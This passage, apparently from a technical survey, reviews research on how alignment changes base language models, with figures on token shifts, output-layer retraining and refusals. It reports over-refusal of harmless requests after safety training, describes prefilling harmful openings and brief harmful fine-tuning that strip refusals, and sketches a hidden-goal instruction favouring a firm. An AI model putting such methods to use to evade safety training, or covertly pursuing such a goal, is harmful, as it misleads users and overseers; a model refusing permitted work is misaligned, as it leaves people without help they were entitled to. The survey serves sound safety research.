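Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They gave a chat model a question, such as which breed of dog is the smallest, and had it write an answer by always taking its most probable next token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, and recorded where it ranked the chat model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

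Lin and colleagues (2024) compared three pairs of base and chat models token by token on 1,000 instructions, 800 of them ordinary and 200 designed to elicit harmful answers. They give the exact shares in the conference version of the paper.

| Base model and chat model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
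| Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

For Llama-2-7B-chat, 92.2% of tokens were among the base model's top three. In the answer about dogs, "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were all unshifted. The two models' predictions also became more similar as the answer went on. The KL at each position fell, the base model's probability for the chat model's token rose close to 1 near the end, and after about the fifth token, that token's average rank in the base model was better than fifth.

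The shifted tokens included greetings and thanks, openings such as "Here" that lead into a list, and the start of "Remember", which usually introduces closing advice. They also included "cannot", "sorry", "However", "never", "harmful" and "ethical". Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment mainly concerns stylistic tokens, and they counted safety disclaimers as stylistic.

This comparison improves on most logged KL values because its reference is a raw text predictor rather than an earlier assistant. It also shows that a model can agree closely with its base model without a KL penalty. Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct were trained with SFT, which has no KL term, and they agreed with their base models more often than the chat model trained with RLHF did.

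### Three examples in place of training

If training changes so little, a good prompt might replace it. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, made up of a general instruction and three sample exchanges. They put it before each question and let the base model continue. GPT-4 graded the answers to ordinary questions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT graded the answers to harmful requests for safety.

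With this prompt, Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its fine-tuned version. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 also scored higher than its chat version (4.74 against 4.67), but Llama-2-7B scored lower than its chat version (4.33 against 4.47). When human annotators compared the two Mistral models, they preferred the prompted base model in 20% of cases and the fine-tuned one in 9%, and saw no difference in the rest.

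But the prompt specifies more than style. It instructs the assistant to be honest and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content "even if it may be helpful". In one of its three examples, the assistant declines to advise on torturing a friend who stole some money. When the researchers kept the instruction but only one example, a harmless one about renewable energy, the large Llama-2 still scored 4.88 for safety, compared with 1.50 without the instruction or any examples. The base model could evidently write as a careful assistant would when the text called for one. That supports the idea that training selects among writers the model can already imitate, but the writer selected by this prompt came with a rule about what to refuse as well as a style.

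*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. Most fine-tuned models scored higher, and the gap was large for strong ones. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with the URIAL prompt, while the released GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 8.99. On the second turn alone, the scores were 5.04 and 9.03. In later tests, adding two-turn examples to the prompt closed part of the second-turn gap for Llama-3.1-8B.

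Zhao and colleagues also found that the prompt contributed less than it had seemed to. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable token and discouraged repetition. With those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples, against 7.00 with the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues sampled more freely, the base model's answers got much worse, while the fine-tuned model's hardly changed. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the probabilities of tokens ranked well below the top one, which a comparison of the most probable tokens doesn't measure.

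Another of their tests separated the style of the examples from their content. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 on the first turn with no examples and 6.95 with three complete ones. With the three answers but not the questions, it scored 6.83, as one would expect if the examples helped mainly through their style. But pairing answers of the right kind with the wrong questions gave a score of 6.26, about the same as using no examples.

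### What a count of tokens leaves out

The most important limit of the token study is that the base model predicts each token from the chat model's earlier words instead of writing its own answer. Once an answer has begun "I'm sorry, but I cannot", almost any competent predictor will continue with a refusal, and the rest of the answer counts as agreement. In an answer of 300 tokens, an agreement rate of 77.7% leaves about 67 positions where the base model ranks a different token first. These disagreements are most common at the start, so a base model writing on its own would usually begin a different answer within a few words.

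Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat agree on 77.7% of tokens, but Lin and colleagues report very different safety scores for them. Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 out of 5 when it answered by itself, using the same plain question-and-answer template as in the token study. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 5.00.

Feeding in the new model's words is reasonable in itself, and the whole-response KL does the same. But turning the result into a share of positions is a problem, because every position then counts equally. Lin and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, and it wrongly answered "No". The base model with the URIAL prompt correctly answered "Yes". A single word separates the true answer from the false one, and after "No" the base model would probably have predicted most of the words in "Facebook did not change its name".

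Ranks also hide changes in probability. In an answer about the creators of Superman, the chat model wrote that they were two American comic book "artists", a token to which it gave a probability of 48%. The base model gave "artists" 13% and "writers" 58%. Because "artists" ranked third in the base model, the study counted the position as marginal, although the token's probability had more than tripled. The KL at that position is roughly 0.4 nats, which is large for a choice that matters so little. Ranks can also hide a change that matters a lot. Suppose a base model starts its reply to a dangerous request with "Sorry" 51% of the time and "Sure" 49% of the time, and training changes these to 99% and 1%. The position counts as unshifted because the top token is the same, but under ordinary sampling the model has gone from complying about half the time to almost never complying.

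Classifying words such as "cannot" and "However" as style is also questionable, because style, as defined earlier, could change without changing what the model brings about. "However" may only join two sentences, but it may also turn an answer from yes to no. "Cannot" often means that the user doesn't get what they asked for. When asked for a clever twist for a murder mystery, Llama-2-70B-chat refused because the topic might cause harm or discomfort, while the prompted base model offered ten ideas. Rewording the refusal in the base model's tone would not give the user a twist. A list of frequent shifted words can't show how often they change the outcome in this way. Testing that would require replacing each shifted word with the base model's choice, letting the answer continue, and checking whether the outcome changed.

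The study gave the chat model Meta's standard system prompt, which includes instructions to be helpful, respectful and honest, but gave the base model only the question and the answer so far. This makes the difference between the models look larger than it is, because some of the shifted tokens may result from the prompt rather than the training.

*Nudging* (2024) found that base and chat models tend to disagree where the base model is uncertain, and that chat models of different sizes tend to agree with each other there. Its decoding method uses these few points of disagreement to control the output. A large base model writes until its confidence in the next token drops below a threshold, a small chat model supplies the next word, and the base model then continues. The base model may write most of the tokens, but the small model supplies words where the answer could have gone several ways.

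### Reasoning models and mathematics

The chat models in the token study wrote short answers. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of test to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. The test compared its tokens with those that much smaller models from the same family rated most likely. As the context grew, disagreement with a base model and an ordinary instruction-tuned model fell quickly to about 20% of positions, then rose and stayed near 30%.

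The words the models disagreed on, "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", still looked like matters of style. They clustered at the start of sentences, where the disagreement rate was about 40%, and it fell to 15% within a few tokens. But "wait" at the start of a sentence often begins a check of the previous step, which may change the result. The difference in size, 32 billion parameters against 1.5 billion, could explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it, since a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout. RLVR can also change only a few tokens and still have a large effect on results.

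Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, challenged the hypothesis by measuring ability. They fine-tuned one copy of the base model Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. They then had GPT-4o compare the answers, using the instructions from the LIMA study. It preferred the LIMA copy's answers in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K copy's in 0.24%.

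With more training problems, formatting mistakes nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full 7,500. Across several tasks and model families, accuracy rose as a power of the number of examples. So the hypothesis describes format well but mathematical skill badly, unless the extra examples only made existing skill easier to use, a possibility that Raghavendra and colleagues leave open. These results don't measure values directly, but they cast doubt on preference scores as evidence that only style has changed, because a judge that overlooks an arithmetic error in a pleasant answer could also overlook a change in the model's priorities.

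### Changing only the output layer

Chen and colleagues gave a testable definition of "superficial" knowledge. A language model processes a text through many layers, which produce a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each position. A final output layer turns each hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Knowledge is superficial under this definition if changing only the output layer, with all earlier layers frozen, can reproduce it.

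To extract it, they ran a base model and its chat version on the same text and adjusted the base model's output layer until its token probabilities were as close as possible to the chat model's. They measured closeness by forward KL, which averages over the chat model's probabilities. The questions used for this fitting came from the same four datasets as the separate test questions. These are the results for Llama-2.

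| Measure | 7B base | 7B, new output layer | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B, new output layer | 13B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harmfulness grade on dangerous requests | 66% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Toxicity score | 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K problems solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| True and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |

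The new layer reproduced the whole improvement in safety and toxicity. Across the two models, it recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. Other model families showed a similar pattern, with only about a quarter of the mathematics gain recovered for Mistral-7B. The new layer brought the KL divergence from the chat model close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens, where it had been largest, but more divergence remained at later tokens.

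In one of their examples, the task is to find the total cost of some pastries, and the final step is to add 204, 160 and 330. The base model with the new output layer set out the steps neatly but wrote 894, while the chat model wrote the correct total, 694. Given the chat model's own working up to that point, the original base model would still have put 8 where the chat model put 6. So the shifted token carried content, but a count of positions would record it as one disagreement among a hundred or so.

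By the definitions used here, a stable tendency to refuse dangerous requests is a candidate for a value, even if changing one layer is enough to install it. The safety result therefore doesn't prove that safety training is only style. "Superficial" in this study refers to the part of the network that changed, and the effect on behavior was large, with dangerous answers falling from two thirds of requests to none. An output layer can raise the score of "cannot" for dangerous requests but not harmless ones only if their hidden states differ, so the base model must already have represented the difference in some form. Training then connected that difference to a refusal.

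The tendency may not be stable. The test requests came from the same collection as the training requests, so these results don't show whether it holds for disguised or unfamiliar ones. Further fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-chat on examples meant to alter its identity raised the rate of worst-grade answers from 0 to 96%. Chen and colleagues then applied a version of the extracted change to the model's token scores, and the rate fell to 8%.

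### Measuring the change in bits

A more recent definition drops the question of which layer changes and asks how much information the change requires. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

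Here θ stands for the model's weights, *T* for the task and δ for a target score. *P* is a program that can use the weights, and the complexity is the length in bits of the shortest such program that reaches the target. On this reading, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one with a pretrained model.

No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers built short ones and used their lengths as upper limits on the shortest length. Some programs contained a compressed prompt. Others contained either compressed training examples and the code to fine-tune on them, or a small set of extra weights. The researchers compressed text with the model itself, which encodes a passage of probability *p* in about log₂(1/*p*) bits, so text with a high probability under the model adds little to a program's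 length.

Very short programs raised scores substantially. The pretrained models initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, and a program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Another of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score for translation into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Further gains required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and the smaller SmolLM3 kept improving until programs reached around 6 gigabytes. Once the models had gone through their ordinary post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. That training had included GSM8K's practice problems, which may explain part of the effect.

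This partly settles the argument with Raghavendra and colleagues, because both sides can be right if the first large gain takes few bits and the last few points take many. It also affects how to interpret Chen and colleagues' work on the output layer. Retraining only that layer gave neither short programs nor high scores for Olmo3-7B, so a change can be confined to one part of a network and still take a lot of information to specify.

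### Whether a short change must be a shallow one

Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe models as "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned", to avoid confusion with the AI safety literature. The caution is justified, because program length measures how much someone has to add to a model, not what the addition will do. The instruction "In every answer, favour the interests of Acme Ltd and never mention it" describes a goal in 71 characters, or 568 bits uncompressed, about an eighth of the length of the program that taught Olmo3-32B to solve most of its mathematics problems. An instruction with the opposite goal, to work against Acme, would be about as long.

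A short description doesn't imply a small KL either. The instruction "Answer in French" is only three words long, but the KL from a model that would have answered in English is enormous. A model that has memorised the telephone numbers of a thousand strangers takes far more bits to specify, yet its KL on ordinary questions may be close to zero. The length of the description counts once for the whole change, while KL adds up over every response the change affects.

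Short changes may be less worrying than this suggests. A short change has to rely on what the weights already contain, so any goal it produces is likely to be one the model could already portray. That goal could still be a bad one, since a base model can also portray swindlers.

The better reason is that writing a goal down doesn't make a model pursue it. A base model that reads the sentence about Acme may recommend the firm when someone asks for a supplier, then stop pursuing the goal halfway through a long task. It might take many more bits to make the model find other ways to serve Acme's interests when the obvious one is blocked. If goals follow the same pattern as GSM8K, a rough version of a goal takes few bits and a dependable one takes many. Even a rough version could do damage in an assistant that answers millions of people.

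Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their measure to dangerous abilities, to judge how much easier releasing a model's weights would make an unsafe task. A short program would then be a reason for alarm. The same method could measure how long a program is needed to give a model a goal. Researchers would score the model on how often it serves Acme in situations the program does not mention, and search for the shortest program that reaches a given score. The main experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, so where a goal would fall on the curve is still unknown.

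## Refusals that rest on the first few words

Chat models differ most from their base models at the start of a response, and responses to dangerous requests usually start with a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) investigates how much of a model's safety depends on those opening words. It introduces the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes mainly the first few tokens of a response, enough to produce a basic refusal and little more. The weakness of this training is that the model stays close to its base model through most of a harmful answer.

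### KL along a harmful answer

To measure this, Qi and colleagues needed harmful text, which a chat model rarely writes. They took 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark and used a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused such requests to answer them. They then gave a chat model and its base model each instruction with the first part of its answer, and calculated the KL between the two models' predictions for the next token. They repeated this at every position in the answer. The chat models were versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B.

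For both pairs, the KL was much higher at the first few tokens than later. A few words into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the rest almost as its base model would. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero but, if that token appears anyway, gives the remaining tokens a probability of one. The whole answer then has a probability of zero, so the model passes an ordinary safety test.

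"Shallow" is relative here. On the same set of instructions, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a KL of about 1.8 nats at early positions for Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.5 nats at late ones. Half a nat per token adds up to 50 nats over a hundred tokens, so the chat model had changed at late positions too. Much of that late change may be stylistic, since the tokens the base model favoured more than the chat model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words.

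### Supplying the refusal by hand

Even a base model with no safety training can give far fewer harmful answers when its reply starts with a refusal written for it. Qi and colleagues tested this by fixing the first words of replies from Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, letting the models continue freely, and using GPT-4 to judge the results. With no set phrase, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. When the replies began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%.

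"I apologize" alone left both rates at about 14%. An apology sets a tone, but the writer may still go on to help. "But I cannot" commits the writer to not helping, so most plausible continuations are safe.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, obtained a similar effect without fixing the opening. They selected the 50 tokens whose probability in refusals rose most between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and a comma. Raising the scores of all 50 at every step cut the base model's rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas raising the scores of 50 random tokens gave a rate of 35%. Blocking the 50 selected tokens increased the rate only from 33.5% to 41.5%, so the base model had other ways of declining. The test used only harmful requests, and constantly raising the score of "cannot" might make a model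 refuse harmless ones too.

### Six steps of fine-tuning

A change confined to a few tokens may also be easy to reverse. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test instructions before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. Each step used 64 examples, so six steps used at most 384, counting repeats. The KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original chat model was again largest at the first few tokens.

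Fast removal alone is weak evidence of shallowness, because a deep disposition could also be easy to train away. In a second, more informative experiment, Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning but constrained the model to stay close to the original chat model's probabilities, strongly on the first five tokens and weakly on the rest. The harmful rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%.

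The same constraint limited the accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data. Training on summaries of conversations raised Llama's rate of harmful answers to 23.4% without the constraint and to 3.2% with it, and the constrained model learned to summarise almost as well. On school mathematics, the constraint lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%.

This constraint acted mainly on the tokens that decide whether the model refuses. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a uniform KL penalty did worse because it let the refusals decay when it was weak and kept the model from learning its new task when it was strong. They therefore applied the penalty only to their safety tokens. Even when such a constraint works, it may preserve only the opening of a refusal. The tests let the model begin with its usual refusal, so they don't show how it would have continued if its response had started by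 complying.

### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues suggested that refusals depend on the first few words because training rarely teaches a model to recover from a bad start. People who write example answers for SFT do not write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, the model learns from its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad start to learn from.

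Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a next-token predictor's tendency to continue a text the way it began. The token study showed that a base model given the opening of a chat model's answer already predicts most of what follows, so training on the rest of a refusal teaches it little.

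The size of the effect follows from the SFT loss. When a model trains on a token to which it gives probability *p*, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. This factor is 0.98 if the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2%, and 0.01 if it gives a later word 99%. Lyu and colleagues prove that when late tokens are nearly certain and the training steps are small enough, the model's late predictions stay close to the base model's throughout training. Their proof covers both SFT and DPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. DPO shows the model harmful answers as the rejected half of each pair, but the later tokens in those answers are also predictable, so they get little push.

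Real text is less predictable than the proof assumes. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, in both refusals and harmful answers, but Lyu and colleagues count values around 0.5 as high for open-ended text. At that probability, the push is still 0.5. The account therefore explains why learning concentrates at the start, but it doesn't imply that learning stops completely after that. Bach and colleagues propose instead that learning signals weaken at later positions because those tokens depend on longer contexts and influence fewer later predictions. Both explanations predict the largest change at the start, so the KL curves can't be used to tell them apart.

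*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) derives a related result for RL with a KL penalty. At each point in a response, the expected harm is how harmful the response will be on average if the model continues in its usual way. The reward pushes on a token only if choosing it instead of another would change the expected harm. Once the outcome is settled, every choice leads to the same expected harm, so the push is zero. Young calls the last position where the choice still matters the "harm horizon". If the weight on avoiding harm is small, the KL at each position is at most proportional to how much information the token there gives about the outcome.

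Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep safety, however well the optimisation works. This is too strong, because the first few words settle the outcome only if the model never changes course after them. Suppose a base model begins its reply to a dangerous request by refusing 30% of the time and agreeing 70% of the time, and that after agreeing it backs out 1% of the time. A safe response earns a reward of 1, a harmful one earns 0, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy under the penalised objective then agrees only 2.3% of the time, and backs out in 99.6% of those cases. The penalised optimum can therefore be deeply safe. Training may never reach that optimum, because only 7 in 1,000 of the base model's responses agree and then back out, and such examples become even rarer as the model learns to refuse at once.

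### A selected character or a habit of opening

One reading of these results is that training only selects a cautious writer whom the base model could already imitate. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes this view. It starts from findings that RL mostly redistributes reasoning abilities acquired in pretraining, and argues that safety training likewise raises the probability of refusals the model could already produce. On this view, the model can still write harmful content, and its refusals are unlikely to extend to unfamiliar attacks. A harsher reading is that training produced only a habit of starting responses in a certain way, which doesn't deserve to be called a value.

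When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases. This is the obvious evidence for the harsher reading, but the selection reading predicts it too. An answer that begins helpfully suggests that its writer is willing to help, so a model that imitates writers should continue as a willing one. The rate also levelled off, reaching only 57% after forty harmful tokens, though some of the remaining answers may have been failures to write anything useful.

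A better test forces the same choice on a model before and after training and compares the replies. In *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models stated the user's intent, wrote either REFUSE or COMPLY, and then replied. The two starting models were already assistants and could follow this format from instructions alone, without the paper's RL training. When the researchers wrote REFUSE for them, every reply was safe, as the selection reading predicts. When the researchers wrote COMPLY, the starting models became much less safe, while the RL-trained models remained far safer. For one trained version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, forcing COMPLY made almost no difference. Training had therefore affected the reply itself as well as the choice of label.

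Other evidence suggests that a model can still detect that an answer is harmful while it continues to write it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer makes the model refuse again. The model's internal state at that marker also distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer grows longer.

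Neither reading fits all of this evidence. Llama-2-7B-chat refused requests in eleven categories of harm, which is broader than a stock reply to a few known questions. But a value, as defined here, should also hold in situations that were not in the model's training, and these refusals often failed when only the beginning of the answer changed.

### Training that reaches further into the response

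Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer, using 256 examples built from a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, sometimes interrupting it mid-sentence. They also trained on ordinary requests paired with the original model's replies, to preserve its other behaviour. After this training, starting the model's reply with five harmful tokens led to a harmful answer in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%. With forty tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's score for general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. On harmful answers, its KL divergence from the base model at later tokens was much higher than before this training.

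Training a model to refuse after a longer bad start still teaches it a narrow skill. Lyu and colleagues placed short harmful passages in the middle of refusals, after the model had already been declining for some time. A model trained to recover from bad starts continued harmfully in 34.3% of cases when the passage was 100 tokens long. They then trained a model on passages at varying positions, choosing for each example the position from which it was most likely to continue harmfully. This reduced the rate to 5.9% and protected against bad starts about as well as the earlier method. They argue that a model should be able to break off a harmful answer at any point, wherever the harm began.

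Bach and colleagues did not retrain the chat model, but at each step lowered the score of tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. The KL from the base model then stayed between 10 and 6 nats per token, instead of falling from 1.8 to 0.5. Harmful answers after a four-token bad start fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general tests changed by only a point or two.

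Safety training can also change the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded such models for identifying harmful intent in their reasoning, keeping both the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, making the two consistent, and offering safe advice where possible. They mixed safety prompts with mathematics and programming tasks, and removed the part of each safety update that would have worked against those tasks. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the share of safe responses to a set of disguised harmful requests rose from 53% to 98%. On a benchmark that also examines the reasoning, the share of responses with sound safety reasoning rose from 25% to 78%. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test stayed at about 93%.

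The per-token KL from the starting model stayed high on safety prompts and was very low on general prompts. The starting model was already trained to reason, so the KL measures drift from an assistant-like model rather than from a raw text predictor. Training included a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001. Even if the penalty applied to the sum over a response, a drift of 100 nats would lower the reward by 0.1, while the four safety rewards can add up to 4.

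Ma and colleagues kept the change near the beginning of the response but trained the model to make an explicit decision there. In one version, a program rewarded the model for writing REFUSE in a conversation known to be harmful or COMPLY in a harmless one, provided it also wrote a reply. The average share of safe responses in harmful conversations rose from 60% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 66% with the new instructions alone and 90% after training. To isolate the effect of training, they measured the KL divergence between the trained and untrained models under the same instructions. It was spread over the model's assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded.

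They calculated the KL on replies by the original model, which contain no assessment or decision, and marked where the trained model's decision would usually fall. The location of the peak is therefore weaker evidence than the forced-choice experiment that the decision controls the reply. Both models also differed from the original model at every position, because their instructions were different from the original model's. A developer who compared only the trained and original models would have counted the effect of the prompt as an effect of training.

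### How to read a low KL on dangerous requests

Low KL from the base model is not a sign of good values. The base model itself has a KL of zero, and for Llama-2-7B it has a harmful rate of 68.6% on dangerous requests. The methods that made refusals more robust moved the model further from its reference model on the same kind of text.

A high KL doesn't show that a model is safe either. Six steps of harmful fine-tuning also moved a model far on dangerous requests, but away from a chat model that refused them. Interpreting the size of the drift requires knowing how the reference model behaves and which way the fine-tuned model moved.

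A low KL on general prompts also doesn't mean that safety training left the model's responses to harmless requests unchanged. Sun and colleagues also tested harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The original 7B model wrongly refused 4.7% of them. Safety training without harmless examples of this kind raised the rate to 47.7%, and adding such examples brought it down to 22.3%. The model trained by Ma and colleagues with the label reward refused 20% of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 10% for the original. An average over mathematics and general questions could easily hide this change, because it affects requests near the boundary between harmless and harmful.

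The drift that makes refusals deeper may also barely show up in a training log. The logged KL is computed on responses that the model writes itself, while the curves for harmful answers come from text supplied by the researchers. In the example with a 30% refusal rate, the ideal policy agrees at the start of 2.3% of its responses and has a whole-response KL of 1.18 nats from the base model. A shallow model that agrees equally often, but then backs out only as often as the base model does, has a KL of 1.08 nats, just 0.1 lower. If someone else supplies the agreement, though, the shallow model gives a harmful answer 99% of the time and the ideal policy 0.4% of the time.

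## Reinforcement learning that changes few tokens and many outcomes

Refusal training mostly changes the opening words of a response. RLVR on mathematics also changes few words, but they are scattered through the solution. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, counted the changed words, then swapped tokens between the versions of a model from before and after training to see how much those words affect the results.

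### How much of a solution changes

The researchers compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by RLVR on mathematics. One used DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets a token's probability rise further in each update than the usual clipping rule allows. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO under stricter constraints. Each trained model wrote solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The researchers compared each trained model's next-token predictions with the base model's at every position in those solutions.

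Meng and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which is the mean of the KL divergences from each model's prediction to the average of the two predictions. It never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. In the earlier example, where the probability of "tea" rises from 0.5 to 0.9, it is 0.10 nats. They call a divergence high when it exceeds 0.1.

Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Average divergence was highest at the start of a solution and rose a little at the end, where the model formats its answer. Words that direct the reasoning were common at the changed positions, while numerals and operators mostly stayed the same. But the word alone was a poor predictor of whether a position had changed. "The" was among the most frequent words at changed positions, yet most of its occurrences were at positions that had hardly changed.

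These figures leave out the less likely tokens. The models sampled only from the most likely tokens that together reach 70% of the probability, and the researchers applied the same cutoff before comparing the models' distributions. If both models give the same token at least 70%, the measured divergence is zero, even if training has raised another token from 1% to 25%. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the calculation with estimates of the full distributions, which is the more useful comparison for rare actions.

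Training that changes a smaller share of positions can change some of them more. When the researchers trained a 7B model with two settings of DAPO's upper clipping limit, the tighter limit changed fewer positions but changed the most affected ones more.

SFT changed far more than RLVR did. An SFT version of Qwen2.5-32B, trained on 42,000 reasoning examples from a DeepSeek-R1 collection, differed from the base model throughout its responses and more often chose words to which the base model had given low probability. *Sparse but Critical* also compares the weights, using the same amount of data and number of training steps for both methods. SFT changed the weights of the 32B model about 2.4 times as much as RL did, and those of a 7B model about seven times as much. However, the SFT model was trained to copy another model's wording, while the RL models learned from their own solutions, so the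 comparison doesn't separate the training method from the source of the text. Two of the SFT chat models that Lin and colleagues examined had stayed closer to their base models than an RLHF model had to its own.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found the same sparsity in four other pairs of Qwen models. They followed the base model's solutions instead of the trained model's, and found that RL had changed the most probable token at only 1% to 4% of positions. The base model was much less certain at these positions than elsewhere, and *Nudging* found the same with chat models. But DAPO also changed some predictions that its base model had been confident in. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, reports that 5% of the tokens in its test accounted for half of the change in log probability. That test also used mathematics, and the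 guide warns against assuming the same for agents that use tools.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

A changed token might be important or just a side effect of training. To test this, Meng and colleagues had the two models write solutions together.

1. Give both models the problem and the solution so far, and calculate the JS divergence between their predictions for the next token.
2. If the divergence exceeds a fixed threshold, sample the next token from the RL model. Otherwise, sample it from the base model.
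3. Add the token to the solution and return to step 1 until the solution ends.

The base model therefore writes most of the text, and the RL model chooses the word only where their predictions differ by more than a threshold. The reverse experiment switches these roles. The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each problem and set the threshold between 0.03 and 0.1 nats for these models. The table counts only the swaps that changed the word. In the first row, the RL model chose about 75 words per solution, but about half of them were the words the base model would have chosen.

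| Test and RL model | Tokens inserted | Words changed per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | RL into base text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base into RL text | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | RL into base text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base into RL text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
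| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | RL into base text | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base into RL text | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |

With SimpleRL, replacing fewer than 4% of the words in the base model's solutions with the trained model's choices recovered the whole gain that training had produced on AIME 2024. Putting the base model's choices back in about 5% of the trained model's solutions, measured by words, removed that gain. The base model's words mostly made sense in context, and a human reader would often have considered the two models' choices interchangeable.

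The researchers also limited the number of swaps and had the main model finish the solution alone once the limit was reached. Accuracy changed gradually as the limit rose, and even the first few swaps had a measurable effect. So the gain didn't depend on a single word or require all the changes at once.

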